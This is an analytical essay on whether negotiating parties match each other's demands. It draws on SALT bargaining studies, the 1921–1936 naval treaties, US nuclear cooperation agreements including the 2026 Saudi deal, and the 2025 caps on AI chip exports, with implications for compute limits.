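Lloyd Jensen studied the superpowers' disarmament talks after the Second World War in *Soviet-American Bargaining Behavior in the Postwar Disarmament Negotiations* (1963), and in 1984 he published data on the strategic arms talks of 1969–1979, known as SALT. According to Druckman, Soviet concessions in the SALT data were related, after a delay, to the difference between the two sides' rates of concession. This suggests some kind of reaction, but a concession score measures movement from an earlier position, so it cannot explain why a government chose its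 opening position.

*An Application of a Richardson Process Model* (Hopmann and Smith, 1977) is the closest test of Richardson's own model. Hopmann and Smith fitted four variants of his equations to the talks that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In every variant, the stimulus from the other side explained more of both American and Soviet behaviour than any other variable did. Hopmann and Smith took this as strong support for treating negotiation as a reactive process, though they also found several important differences from most arms races.

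Their result shows which influence was largest but not whether demands would settle, because the other side's behaviour could be the best predictor with k at 0.3 or at 1.3. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also complicates the result, since it came in the middle of these negotiations and may have changed the conduct of both governments at once. Negotiators also answer to people at home. Druckman, in *Boundary role conflict*, describes them as watching their own side for its preferences and the other side for signs of movement. If both governments softened their positions after the crisis, the two delegations would have appeared to be responding to each other even if each was following new instructions.

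One side may also take the other's concession as a sign of weakness and harden its position. Stoll and McAndrew (1986), in *Negotiating Strategic Arms Control, 1969-1979*, looked for this inverse reciprocity in Jensen's data on 23 rounds of SALT. They wrote computer routines for three versions of it and three versions of cooperative reciprocity, in which a side answers softness with softness and hardness with hardness. The cooperative versions fitted American and Soviet actions more often, which makes it less likely that the two governments routinely exploited each other's concessions. But the cooperative versions could fit more often and still fit rather poorly, and correctly predicting the direction of a response provides little information about its size.

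Druckman and Harris (1990), in *Alternative models of responsiveness in international negotiation*, then asked what negotiators react to. Using moves from five arms-control negotiations and one about military bases, they compared the three cooperative rules with seven variants. Under the directional rule, a negotiator copies the direction of the other side's last move, as in tit-for-tat. Under the trend rule, the negotiator follows the pattern of the other side's moves over time. Under the comparative rule, the negotiator looks at the difference between the two sides' last moves and adjusts towards the other side's. The comparative rule had clear support in all six cases. They found no sign that negotiators followed a trend, and adding the trend to the comparative rule did not improve its predictions.

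Suppose that A conceded 10 units in the last round and B conceded 2. Under the comparative rule, A will now concede less and B more, until they concede at about the same pace. This resembles the version of Richardson's model that always settles, but here the difference between the parties' moves settles, and their demands need not. If A had instead raised its demand by 10 and B by 2, the same rule would lead both to keep raising their demands by about 6 each round, so the combined demand would grow by about 12. The finding is therefore compatible with both steadily rising demands and steady progress towards a deal, depending on which direction the parties are already moving.

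Druckman's study of the Spanish bases talks shows how a softer party can catch up with a tougher one. Coders classified statements from 22 sessions. Over the talks as a whole, one delegation tended to be soft when the other was hard, with a correlation of −0.59. Just before a session that ended in crisis, the two sides' shares of hard statements differed by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 9 points before a breakthrough or recovery. The gap was also small during the crises, when both sides were hard. Druckman interprets this pattern as "threshold-adjustment", in which the softer side, usually the American one, noticed the gap and toughened its own position to close it.

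This result looks the most like a matching demand, but it comes from seven crisis sessions in a single negotiation. The coders were American and knew which side was speaking. They counted threats and commitments, which need not involve a larger demand. For example, B could double its share of hard statements while still asking for the same 40 units.

### Matched concessions are not matched demands

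Two sides can reciprocate throughout a negotiation without either raising its demands. For example, A might open at 80 and B at 70. If each gives up 10 units, then another 10, then 5, they reach agreement at 55 and 45. According to *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, negotiating parties usually match concessions in this way, and the concessions get smaller as agreement approaches. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that reciprocity requires each side to answer a concession, but not with one of equal size. It adds that without a common measure of value, it is hard to say whether an exchange was reciprocal at all. If A gives up 10 units of compute and B agrees to inspections, only A and B can judge whether B has matched A.

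The studies of SALT mainly show this sort of reciprocity. If governments responded to increases and cuts with equal strength, the same studies could be used to estimate how demands rise. The simple model assumes they do. With k at 0.5, B adds 5 units when A adds 10 and gives up 5 when A gives up 10. Real governments may respond unequally. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Russell Leng's 1993 study of international crises, which found that states respond in kind to coercion more strongly than to cooperation. If the same is true of demands, a value of k estimated from concessions would be too low for predicting an upward ratchet.

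Research on how states treat each other gives some idea of how large k might be. Joshua Goldstein's work on relations between the United States and China found strong inertia and weak reciprocity, with states returning less than they received. If the same held for demands, k would be below 1 and demands would not climb endlessly. A and B could still fail to agree, because a k of 0.8 is also less than full reciprocity. Other researchers cited by Crescenzi and colleagues found no short-term reciprocity between the superpowers, or found that each state's own past behaviour mattered more than its rival's latest move.

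Most of this research covers diplomatic and military behaviour in general, from friendly gestures to threats, and governments may respond differently to a claim to a fixed share of something. A better estimate would compare each party's minimum, private or public, before and after the other announced its own. Concession scores usually start too late for this comparison, because each government may already have raised its demand in response to the other's by the time negotiators table their first proposals.

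## Ratios and parity in naval and missile talks

Diplomatic archives sometimes show what a government wanted before its rival named a figure. They partly show this for the naval conferences that began in Washington in 1921 and for the strategic arms talks of the 1970s. The coded studies of the missile talks scored the moves negotiators made, while minutes and internal memoranda also record how officials justified their demands to each other.

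### Hughes's offer and Japan's reply

On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Conference with a public offer that surprised the other delegations. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years and scrap many of those they had. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) prints the proposal, which goes through the fleets ship by ship. The United States would give up 30 ships of about 846,000 tons, including 15 unfinished ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. The three battle fleets would then stay in a ratio of 10:10:6.

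Hughes expected countries to match each other if they had the chance. "What one may do another may demand the opportunity to rival," he told the delegates. He therefore based the ratio on the ships each navy already had, including those partly built, and tried to keep arguments about national needs out of it.

Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the Japanese delegation, accepted the plan in principle. But within about a week, the press reported his view that Japan should have slightly more than 60%, and that it might want to approach the level of the larger navies in purely defensive ships. Hughes replied in a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that the existing ratio was nearer 10:5 if unfinished ships were counted, and that giving Japan more because of its needs would bring back competitive building. Naval experts from the three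 countries then compared calculations. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), they largely agreed on the figures but not on whether to count ships under construction.

Hughes's announcement of a 60% share for Japan seems to have brought an existing Japanese demand for 70% into the open. On 2 December Kato told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, that Tokyo had worked out a 10:10:7 ratio some time earlier. The minutes appear in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record of a meeting in 1936. Kato had a motive to make the figure look long settled, but Japanese naval planners had studied limits before the conference.

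Kato then looked for a way to accept 60%. He asked Hughes and Balfour how he could justify it to the Japanese public, and suggested that the United States stop fortifying its Pacific islands in return for Japan leaving some of its own unfortified. Navy officials in Tokyo told Kato that they considered 70% "absolutely mandatory" (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*). They also said an agreement was imperative because Japan could not outbuild the United States. In December, the American ambassador, Warren, reported that the emperor's Privy Council understood that Japan would not insist on 70% (*The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*).

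The final treaty included a modified freeze on fortifications. Hughes gave up little by agreeing to it, since he believed Congress would never pay for major bases on Guam and in the Philippines, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. He also had unusually good information about whether Japan would back down. American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of what Tokyo would need to accept 60%, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

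Kato also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just joined the fleet but was on Hughes's scrap list, and Japan kept it. To preserve the balance, the United States finished two more new battleships and Britain gained the right to build two, and all three countries scrapped older ships in exchange. Hughes had proposed long-term ceilings of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. These rose to 525,000 and 315,000. The ratio stayed at 10:10:6, but the combined ceiling rose by 65,000 tons, almost twice the weight of the *Mutsu*.

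### How claims spread to other powers

Hughes had left the French and Italian limits for later. On 5 December the French ambassador told him France feared that the three largest naval powers would settle on a principle that would count against it. The three powers agreed on their ratio on 15 December. The Spectator (1921) reported that the next day France claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, so that its fleet would be as strong as Japan's.

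The timing of France's claim and the comparison with Japan both suggest matching, but the evidence lacks an earlier French figure to compare it with. France had given Hughes a paper on its navy in November, but he said it mostly described the situation and proposed little. The Spectator could not tell whether the claim was serious.

Italy said explicitly that it disliked the French plan but would have to do the same if France carried it out, according to *France's Big Naval Proposal*, a press dispatch from Washington. Together the two programmes would add 700,000 tons to European fleets, and Britain objected because it might have to face both navies at once. Britain was thus reacting to its two rivals' combined forces, as in the three-party version of Richardson's model.

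The chain of demands ended because France backed down within days. Prime Minister Aristide Briand accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships, half of what France had claimed, and Italy received the same. Italy insisted on parity with France, so it would have sought 350,000 tons if France had kept its original claim, but it found 175,000 acceptable once France agreed to that figure.

But France refused to apply the same proportion to cruisers and submarines, as the Evening Post (1921) reported. Britain had tried to have submarines abolished. When that failed, it would not limit the number of cruisers and destroyers it might need to hunt them, according to the New Zealand delegate's official report, Salmond's *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922). During the war, Britain had needed an average of at least 3,000 anti-submarine craft against an average of no more than nine or ten German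 submarines operating near its coasts at any one time. The final treaty put no limit on the number of ships in any of these classes.

The clearest increase was in aircraft carrier tonnage. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. On 30 December Italy said that its allowance was enough for only one ship, and that it needed two to keep one always in service. It asked for double, on condition that no other Mediterranean power got more. France asked for three ships, and Japan for three of the largest size, or 81,000 tons. Hughes observed that the requests reflected the capital-ship ratio, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Arms of France* (1922). Everyone's allowance then went up. For Japan to have 81,000 tons and still only 60% of the American total, the United States had to have 135,000.

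The table compares what Hughes proposed with what the powers agreed. The tonnages given up come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

| Tons | Proposed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships given up by the United States | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Capital ships given up by Britain | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Capital ships given up by Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 |
| Capital-ship ceiling, United States and Britain (each) | 500,000 | 525,000 |
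| Capital-ship ceiling, Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 |
| Carrier ceiling, United States and Britain (each) | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Carrier ceiling, Japan | 48,000 | 81,000 |
| Carrier ceiling, Italy | 27,000 | 60,000 |

The powers made the deepest cuts where they had large, expensive fleets and building programmes they wanted to escape. Carriers were still experimental, and a higher ceiling on them required no power to give anything up at signing.

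### Japan's claim rises to parity

The 60% ratio embittered part of the Japanese navy. On the day Japan accepted it, Kato Kanji, a senior admiral, shouted that war with America had begun. After the navy minister, who shared his surname, died in 1923, Kato Kanji built up a faction that wanted at least 70%. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition to limits, particularly within the Naval General Staff.

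At Geneva in 1927 the United States tried to extend the 10:10:6 ratio to smaller warships, and one of its admirals threatened Japan with an arms race if it refused. The talks failed, partly because the Americans and the British quarrelled over cruisers. Before the London conference of 1930, Kato Kanji campaigned publicly for a 70% ratio and pressed the cabinet to commit to it.

The London treaty nearly gave Japan the 70% ratio it wanted. Japan was allowed 69.75% of American strength in the smaller ships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in battle. The United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers so slowly that Japan would have 72.2% in 1935, before its share fell again. Kato Kanji still maintained that Japan's honour and safety required a clear 70%. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's support to get the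 treaty approved. Six weeks after the approval, a gunman shot Hamaguchi.

Japan then asked for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for each of the three largest navies. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of the second London conference. The fortification freeze also ended. Britain suggested renewing it separately in 1936, but American officials refused because they had accepted it only as part of a wider settlement.

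Japan's demand had risen from 70% to 100% over these years, while the United States had gone on asking for roughly the same ratio. The pressure for the increase came from inside Japan rather than from rising American demands. *Return to great power competition*, a study of Japanese publications on the treaties, found that journalists close to the navy's rival factions had argued over the limits since 1922, and that the navy lost control of this debate after 1930. A published percentage was easy to campaign against because it gave the treaty's opponents a single figure that showed Japan's lower rank, even though the fortification freeze had left Japan in a strong position in the western Pacific.

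### Equal numbers of missiles

In the strategic arms talks, the United States accepted lower numbers and then objected to them. The Interim Agreement of 1972 allowed it 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 44 missile submarines, against 1,618 and 62 for the Soviet Union. *SALT II*, an official Department of Defense history, explains that American missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads, which the agreement did not limit. The agreement also left out bombers, in which the United States led.

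Congress approved the agreement but, in an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. Jackson's request mattered because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senior officials regarded him as the key senator.

Officials then had to decide what should be equal. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and later secretary of state, listed several possibilities, including the numbers of launchers and warheads and the ability to strike back after an attack. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense from 1973, cared most about throw weight, the total load that missiles can carry, because large Soviet missiles might eventually destroy American ones in their silos. Senior military officers wanted equal totals. Their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote that equality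 even at the Soviet level of 2,500 was better than an agreement that gave the Soviets higher numbers.

In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He justified the gap as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that the United States planned to have only 1,976, so it would have had to keep obsolete weapons or buy unnecessary ones to reach even 2,200. He also thought the extra 200 would give the Soviet Union no meaningful military advantage. But he advised Ford to press for equality because of "the adverse political reaction you might suffer".

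Brezhnev conceded that the United States could have the right to 2,400 launchers by 1985, but expected it to agree not to use that right. In November he and Ford met at Vladivostok and settled on 2,400 each. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads that could strike separate targets.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in late 1972 | about 2,200 | about 2,500 |
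| Launchers in American plans, 1974 | 1,976 | – |
| Brezhnev's offer, October 1974 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Vladivostok ceiling | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| American offer on multiple-warhead missiles, mid-1974 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Vladivostok ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles | 1,320 | 1,320 |

This is the best-documented matching demand in either set of talks. Washington claimed 2,400 because Moscow was to have 2,400, and Kissinger's advice rules out military need as the reason. Both American ceilings, and the Soviet ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles, ended up higher than in the earlier offers. The limits on these missiles are not strictly comparable, though, because the American offer would have lasted only until 1979 and the Vladivostok terms ran to 1985.

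### Whether ceilings became targets

The Vladivostok ceiling allowed 424 more launchers than the United States planned to have. There is little sign that the United States started to fill that gap, as it should have if ceilings lead countries to expand their forces. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty based on these ceilings in 1979, and although the Senate never ratified it, both said they would observe it. When President Ronald Reagan abandoned that commitment in 1986, he still expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website.

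The ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles closely followed existing plans. The United States intended to have 550 such missiles on land and 736 on submarines, a total of 1,286. The ceiling of 1,320 allowed all of these and 34 more. The Soviet Union had first tested multiple warheads successfully only in August 1973, so it had to build many more missiles to reach 1,320. But it wanted these missiles anyway, and Ford told his advisers that the Vladivostok levels were lower than every intelligence estimate of what the Soviets might build without an agreement. The ceiling seems to have reflected the two countries' building programmes more than it caused them.

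Under the naval treaties, limits on individual ships drew navies to build up to them more strongly than limits on total fleets did. The United States was slow to build up to its total allowance. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years, and even in 1936 American plans did not aim at full treaty strength before 1942. But the Washington treaty also allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* describes how all five navies then built many of them. An admiral who could not have more battleships had good reason to want the largest permitted cruiser, especially if his rival was building one.

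### An offer to give something up and a claim to rank

Hughes's speech announced a list of ships to scrap and a ratio for the future, which drew different responses. The three powers agreed to give up about 1.78 million of the 1.88 million tons on his list, or 95%. Britain and Japan each fought to keep a prized ship, but neither refused to make large cuts of its own. The three powers took a month to settle the ratio, France immediately claimed equality with Japan, and the ratio was still causing trouble 14 years later.

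One reason for the difference is that all sides can gain from scrapping ships, since each saves money and faces a smaller enemy fleet, whereas one side can rise in rank only if another falls. In the example of 100 units, A could say that it will give up 10 of its 70, or that it needs at least 60. Both describe the same position, but the first invites B to offer cuts of its own, while the second invites it to state its own needs.

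The wording could help only for a while, because B can work out the resulting ratio. In 1921 Japan saw at once that Hughes's proposed sacrifice would leave it with 60% of the American tonnage. The American sacrifice was also smaller than it looked, since Congress was already reluctant to pay for the navy. Kato Tomosaburo, too, had said before the conference that Japan had no chance of completing its own building programme and that he wanted to drop it. Each government was offering to give up ships it might never have finished. A leading AI developer that has just raised the money for its next data centres would find it harder to make such an offer.

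### The case for wider strategy

Many historians would put much less weight on announcements. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, attribute the Washington treaty to financial pressure and fear of American shipyards. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and leaders in both London and Tokyo thought they would lose a building race. In the 1930s the Depression turned Americans inward, and Japanese naval leaders concluded that the United States had the resources for a large fleet but not the will to build one. Costlow goes further, arguing that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. On this view, Japan wanted parity in 1935 because it was expanding in China, and it would have left any treaty that hindered that expansion.

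The timing supports much of this. Japan accepted essentially the same ratio in 1922 that it rejected after 1934, so the ratio alone cannot explain the change. Simple bargaining arithmetic also predicts the change. When Japan expected to lose an arms race, failed talks would have left it much worse off, and it accepted 60% although its navy called 70% mandatory. Once it thought the Americans would not race, it saw little risk in holding out.

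Strategy explains less well what each government chose to ask for. Italy tied its demand to whatever France received. Ford's government insisted on 200 launchers beyond an offer that already exceeded its plans. Kissinger saw no strategic value in the extra launchers and gave a political reason for demanding them. In both sets of talks, governments often based their claims on the figures others had received, while strategy and money seem to have determined how far they pushed those claims before settling or walking out.

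### Why chips are harder to divide than ships

Negotiators in 1921 could list every battleship by name, and Hughes's plan required each power to report when it laid the keel of a new one. He left out naval aircraft because navies could easily adapt them from commercial types. In the 1970s each superpower could count the other's silos and submarines, mostly by satellite. It could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the United States proposed counting every missile as carrying several if its type had ever been tested that way. AI chips are more like the aircraft than the battleships, since the same chip can serve ordinary customers one month and a large training run the next. A state that cannot count its rival's chips may ask for more than equality, to offset any it suspects are hidden.

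Battleships also kept their value for a long time. Under Hughes's plan, a navy could not lay down a replacement until the old ship was 17 years old, so 60% of the American fleet would be worth much the same in 1925 as in 1922. Missiles changed faster, but even Schlesinger expected the Soviet Union to need most of a decade to fit its land-based missiles with multiple warheads. By the estimate cited earlier, the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, developers could reach the same capability with about 1/243 of the computation. The London treaty of 1930 set the same interval before the next naval conference. Negotiators would have to revise a compute ceiling far more often than the naval powers revised theirs, and each state could compare its share with the others' at every revision.

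## Claims to equal treatment over uranium enrichment and AI chips

France compared its battle fleet with Japan's in 1921, and the United States compared its missile allowance with the Soviet Union's in 1974. Governments make similar comparisons when they buy dangerous technology from another state. The exporter has to decide what each buyer may have, and the terms it gives one buyer can become the minimum the next will accept.

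Suppose a supplier, S, allows two customers, X and Y, 30 units of compute each, and X then persuades S to raise its limit to 50. Y can ask for 50 too, and S could agree to both requests because it has no fixed total to divide between them. Y also risks little by asking, since it keeps its 30 units if S refuses, whereas a state that makes a matching demand of a rival may lose the whole agreement.

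The restraint therefore has to come mostly from S. Say that giving X the extra 20 units is worth 10 to S in trade and goodwill, and creates a risk that S counts as a loss of 4. The concession alone leaves S better off by 6. But S has four other customers, and each has a probability q of getting the same 20 units. If each of those deals would carry the same risk and bring S no new benefit, the expected gain falls to 6 − 16q. S then gains from the concession only if q is below three eighths.

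If S expects the others to ask, it may turn X down from the start or give everyone the same terms before anyone complains. A search for public demands will miss such cases, even though S acted because it expected matching demands.

### The UAE's promise and its equal-terms clause

Uranium enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the United States has generally tried to stop the technology from spreading.

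Before American companies can sell a country reactors and fuel, its government needs a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The United Arab Emirates signed one in 2009 that bars it from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), which prints the text, President Barack Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such an obligation before. If the UAE breaks it, the United States may stop cooperating, demand its material back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The UAE had already decided in 2008 to buy its fuel abroad, and the agreement made that policy legally binding.

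The agreement also contains an equal-terms clause, which gives the UAE grounds to seek a revision if a neighbour later receives better terms. According to Obama's message, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of its neighbours. The clause is modelled on a 1981 agreement with Egypt.

The clause covers only what the United States grants to Middle Eastern states without nuclear weapons in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement, so better terms for South Korea would not count. Either party to the UAE agreement may ask for a review at any time, but the terms can change only if both agree. The UAE therefore has a strong argument for getting the same terms as a neighbour, but Washington could still refuse.

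Such a clause can encourage a state to sign early, because it need not fear that a neighbour will get better terms by holding out. It also extends to that state any concessions a neighbour wins later. The clause can only loosen the UAE's limits, because the UAE doesn't have to match a neighbour that accepts stricter ones. In the Richardson model, this pushes the response strength k towards 1 when a neighbour's terms improve and leaves it at zero when they get worse.

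But the clause also gives the supplier a reason not to make the first concession. The economist Thomas Cooper similarly argued in 1986 that a seller who has promised to refund earlier customers if the price falls loses more from each discount, and so has less reason to offer one. An equal-terms clause raises q for S. Washington resisted enrichment in Saudi Arabia for more than a decade, though it also had other reasons.

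### What happened after the Iran deal

The UAE first seemed to reconsider its promise in 2015, because of the terms given to Iran, an adversary. That July, Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers that let it keep enriching uranium under tight limits, while the UAE, a U.S. partner, could not enrich at all. The equal-terms clause did not apply, since the Iran deal was not an American agreement to supply nuclear technology.

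In September, Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing about a call with the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba. CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium* reported that Otaiba had told Royce the UAE no longer felt bound by its agreement and might also seek the right to enrich. Royce recalled the ambassador saying that America's friends would now want what its worst enemy had obtained.

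This comes close to the pattern expected of a matching demand. The UAE had a clear earlier position, another state received better terms, and the ambassador reportedly gave those terms as the reason for reconsidering. But the account is second-hand, and Royce opposed the Iran deal, so he had reason to stress its side effects. In May 2016 Otaiba said publicly that "we are not planning to change our position" (Arms Control Association, *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact*, 2016). If the UAE had tried to match Iran's terms, it had dropped the attempt within nine months.

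In 2021, when the Biden administration was considering a return to the Iran deal, Otaiba used the precedent to argue for tougher terms for Iran. He asked what would stop another country in the region from saying "I want the same deal that the Iranians got", according to The Algemeiner's *UAE Official Says US in Driver’s Seat for Stronger Iran Deal* (2021). A government can warn that others will make matching demands without intending to make one itself.

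### The Saudi agreement of July 2026

Obama had hoped the UAE agreement would become a model for the region, but Saudi Arabia refused to follow it. The Saudis wanted to keep the option to enrich uranium and would not accept the Additional Protocol, an inspection agreement that helps the International Atomic Energy Agency look for undeclared nuclear activities. These refusals held up talks with the United States for years.

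The Trump administration dropped both conditions. The American and Saudi energy ministers signed a 123 agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. According to an analysis of the text by the Arms Control Association (2026), uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched only after a two-year joint study and with both governments' written consent. Enrichment with transferred American technology could reach 5%, or 20% after a second study. In place of the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement provides for extra inspections at sites where the two countries cooperate.

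Saudi Arabia has so far obtained a possible route to enrichment but no permission to enrich. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that the agreement does not oblige the United States to supply sensitive technology, and finds it hard to imagine the study favouring enrichment now. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the kingdom had no reason to enrich in the near term because it did not yet have a reactor. War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) also argues that the text is safer than the leaks had suggested, partly because the study must consider proliferation risk, but still raises concerns about the precedent.

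Other parts of the deal are unclear or secret. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Davenport (2026), *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another partner after ten years if the study's findings were unfavorable to it. Two side letters are classified. Trump wrote that there would be no enrichment, and then made the deal depend on Saudi recognition of Israel, a condition that is not in the text.

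The table compares the terms with those of the UAE and South Korea.

| | UAE | South Korea | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Prohibited | Possible with US consent | Possible with US consent after a two-year study |
| Highest level | – | Below 20% | 5%, or 20% after a second study |
| Additional Protocol | Required | In force | Not required |
| American enrichment technology | Excluded | Not on offer | Possible after further talks |

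The United States gave way partly for commercial reasons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the agreement would stop Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China or Russia, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI as *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. A customer with a second supplier has more leverage because the first supplier may lose the sale if it refuses. But the threat of turning to China or Russia was weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Menton notes that neither country has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to its clients.

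### Whether anyone has claimed the same terms

The UAE has the clearest grounds for a claim, because Saudi Arabia is a neighbour without nuclear weapons and now has an agreement that does not rule out enrichment. Menton and the Arms Control Association both note that the UAE could ask for a revision. It does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

The UAE had good reasons to wait. On 3 December the Saudi agreement still faced a Senate vote, and it was due to take effect after 14 December unless both chambers voted to stop it, which Trump could veto. The newly elected Congress might also make the agreement hard to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). If the UAE claimed identical terms at this point, it would gain a two-year study and perhaps the contents of two letters it may not have seen. In a year or two it could make the same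 claim for something more definite.

The UAE also has more to lose than the customer Y in the simple example. It already runs a nuclear power plant at Barakah, whose South Korean reactors contain a lot of American technology. *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), a commentary in the UAE newspaper The National, describes the UAE as determined to stay on good terms with Washington and its other nuclear suppliers. It mentions that countries with 123 agreements might have the right to renegotiate them, but does not urge the UAE to do so.

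South Korea is already asking for more freedom to enrich uranium, but it began asking before the Saudi agreement was signed. A joint statement in November 2025, after an October summit, covered Seoul's wish to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Formal talks opened in June 2026, several weeks before the Saudi signing. The signed agreement therefore cannot have prompted the Korean demand, though it could have made Seoul press harder.

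Some South Korean commentators did use the Saudi deal to argue for wider Korean rights. Four days after the signing, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the deal strengthened Korea's case. The headline of Noude's (2026) article, *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*, went further, stating that Seoul wanted the same right to enrich uranium as Saudi Arabia. But the editorial is not a government statement, and the talks Noude describes began before the Saudi agreement was signed.

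The foreign ministry gave a different reason for expecting progress. The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026) reported that the ministry linked the nuclear talks to South Korea's planned investments of $200 billion in the United States. The second round of talks, planned for July, still had no date on 1 October. An American official later said he saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment but many issues to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. It was mainly the press that cited Saudi Arabia in public, though Korean negotiators may have done so in private.

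Iran may be the next to use the precedent. It has long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face, and Trump has suggested that it should suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to resist a long suspension if Saudi Arabia could have enrichment technology in about two years. Iran would then be demanding equal treatment with a rival, as Japan did when it compared its fleet with the American one. In 2018, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised that his country would "follow suit as soon as possible" if Iran built a bomb.

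Strict terms have spread much less than Washington hoped. Menton counts 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the "gold standard" of renouncing enrichment and reprocessing. Customers have reason to cite a neighbour's looser terms but not its stricter ones, so the supplier has to argue alone for the stricter precedent. The Saudi agreement has now weakened that argument.

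Generous terms can still be hard for other countries to copy. Saudi Arabia agreed to build its nuclear programme with American companies and other approved suppliers. Menton suggests that Washington might not accept the same inspection arrangement from a country that also buys elsewhere. The UAE has South Korean reactors, so if it demanded the Saudi terms, an American negotiator could ask it to accept the Saudi supplier conditions too.

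### The caps on AI chips

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world's buyers of AI chips into three groups. It placed no cap on 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It kept tight restrictions on China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most remaining countries could each import advanced chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

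That cap had some flexibility. A government could double it to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company that met the security requirements could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the national cap.

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of 18, and the other 17 faced a cap. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which is not an EU member, were all capped. All three objected and sought the access that close partners had. On the day the administration announced the rule, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU should be able to buy advanced American chips without limitations. They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

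These were demands for equal status, which leave the supplier less room to compromise than demands for a larger number. If Poland had asked for 80,000 chips, Washington could have offered 65,000, but a country is either on the list or not. Equality with Germany also meant the right to buy any number of chips. And if Washington had admitted Poland, the other 16 capped EU members would have had an obvious reason to ask for the same.

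Status was probably not the only concern. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One such centre in Poland would have needed twice the country's basic cap, so Polish officials could have objected to the cap even if every other country had the same one. Offering Poland 200,000 chips but leaving it off the list would have helped separate the two motives. If Poland had still complained, status would have been the better explanation. The rule did not last long enough for anyone to try this.

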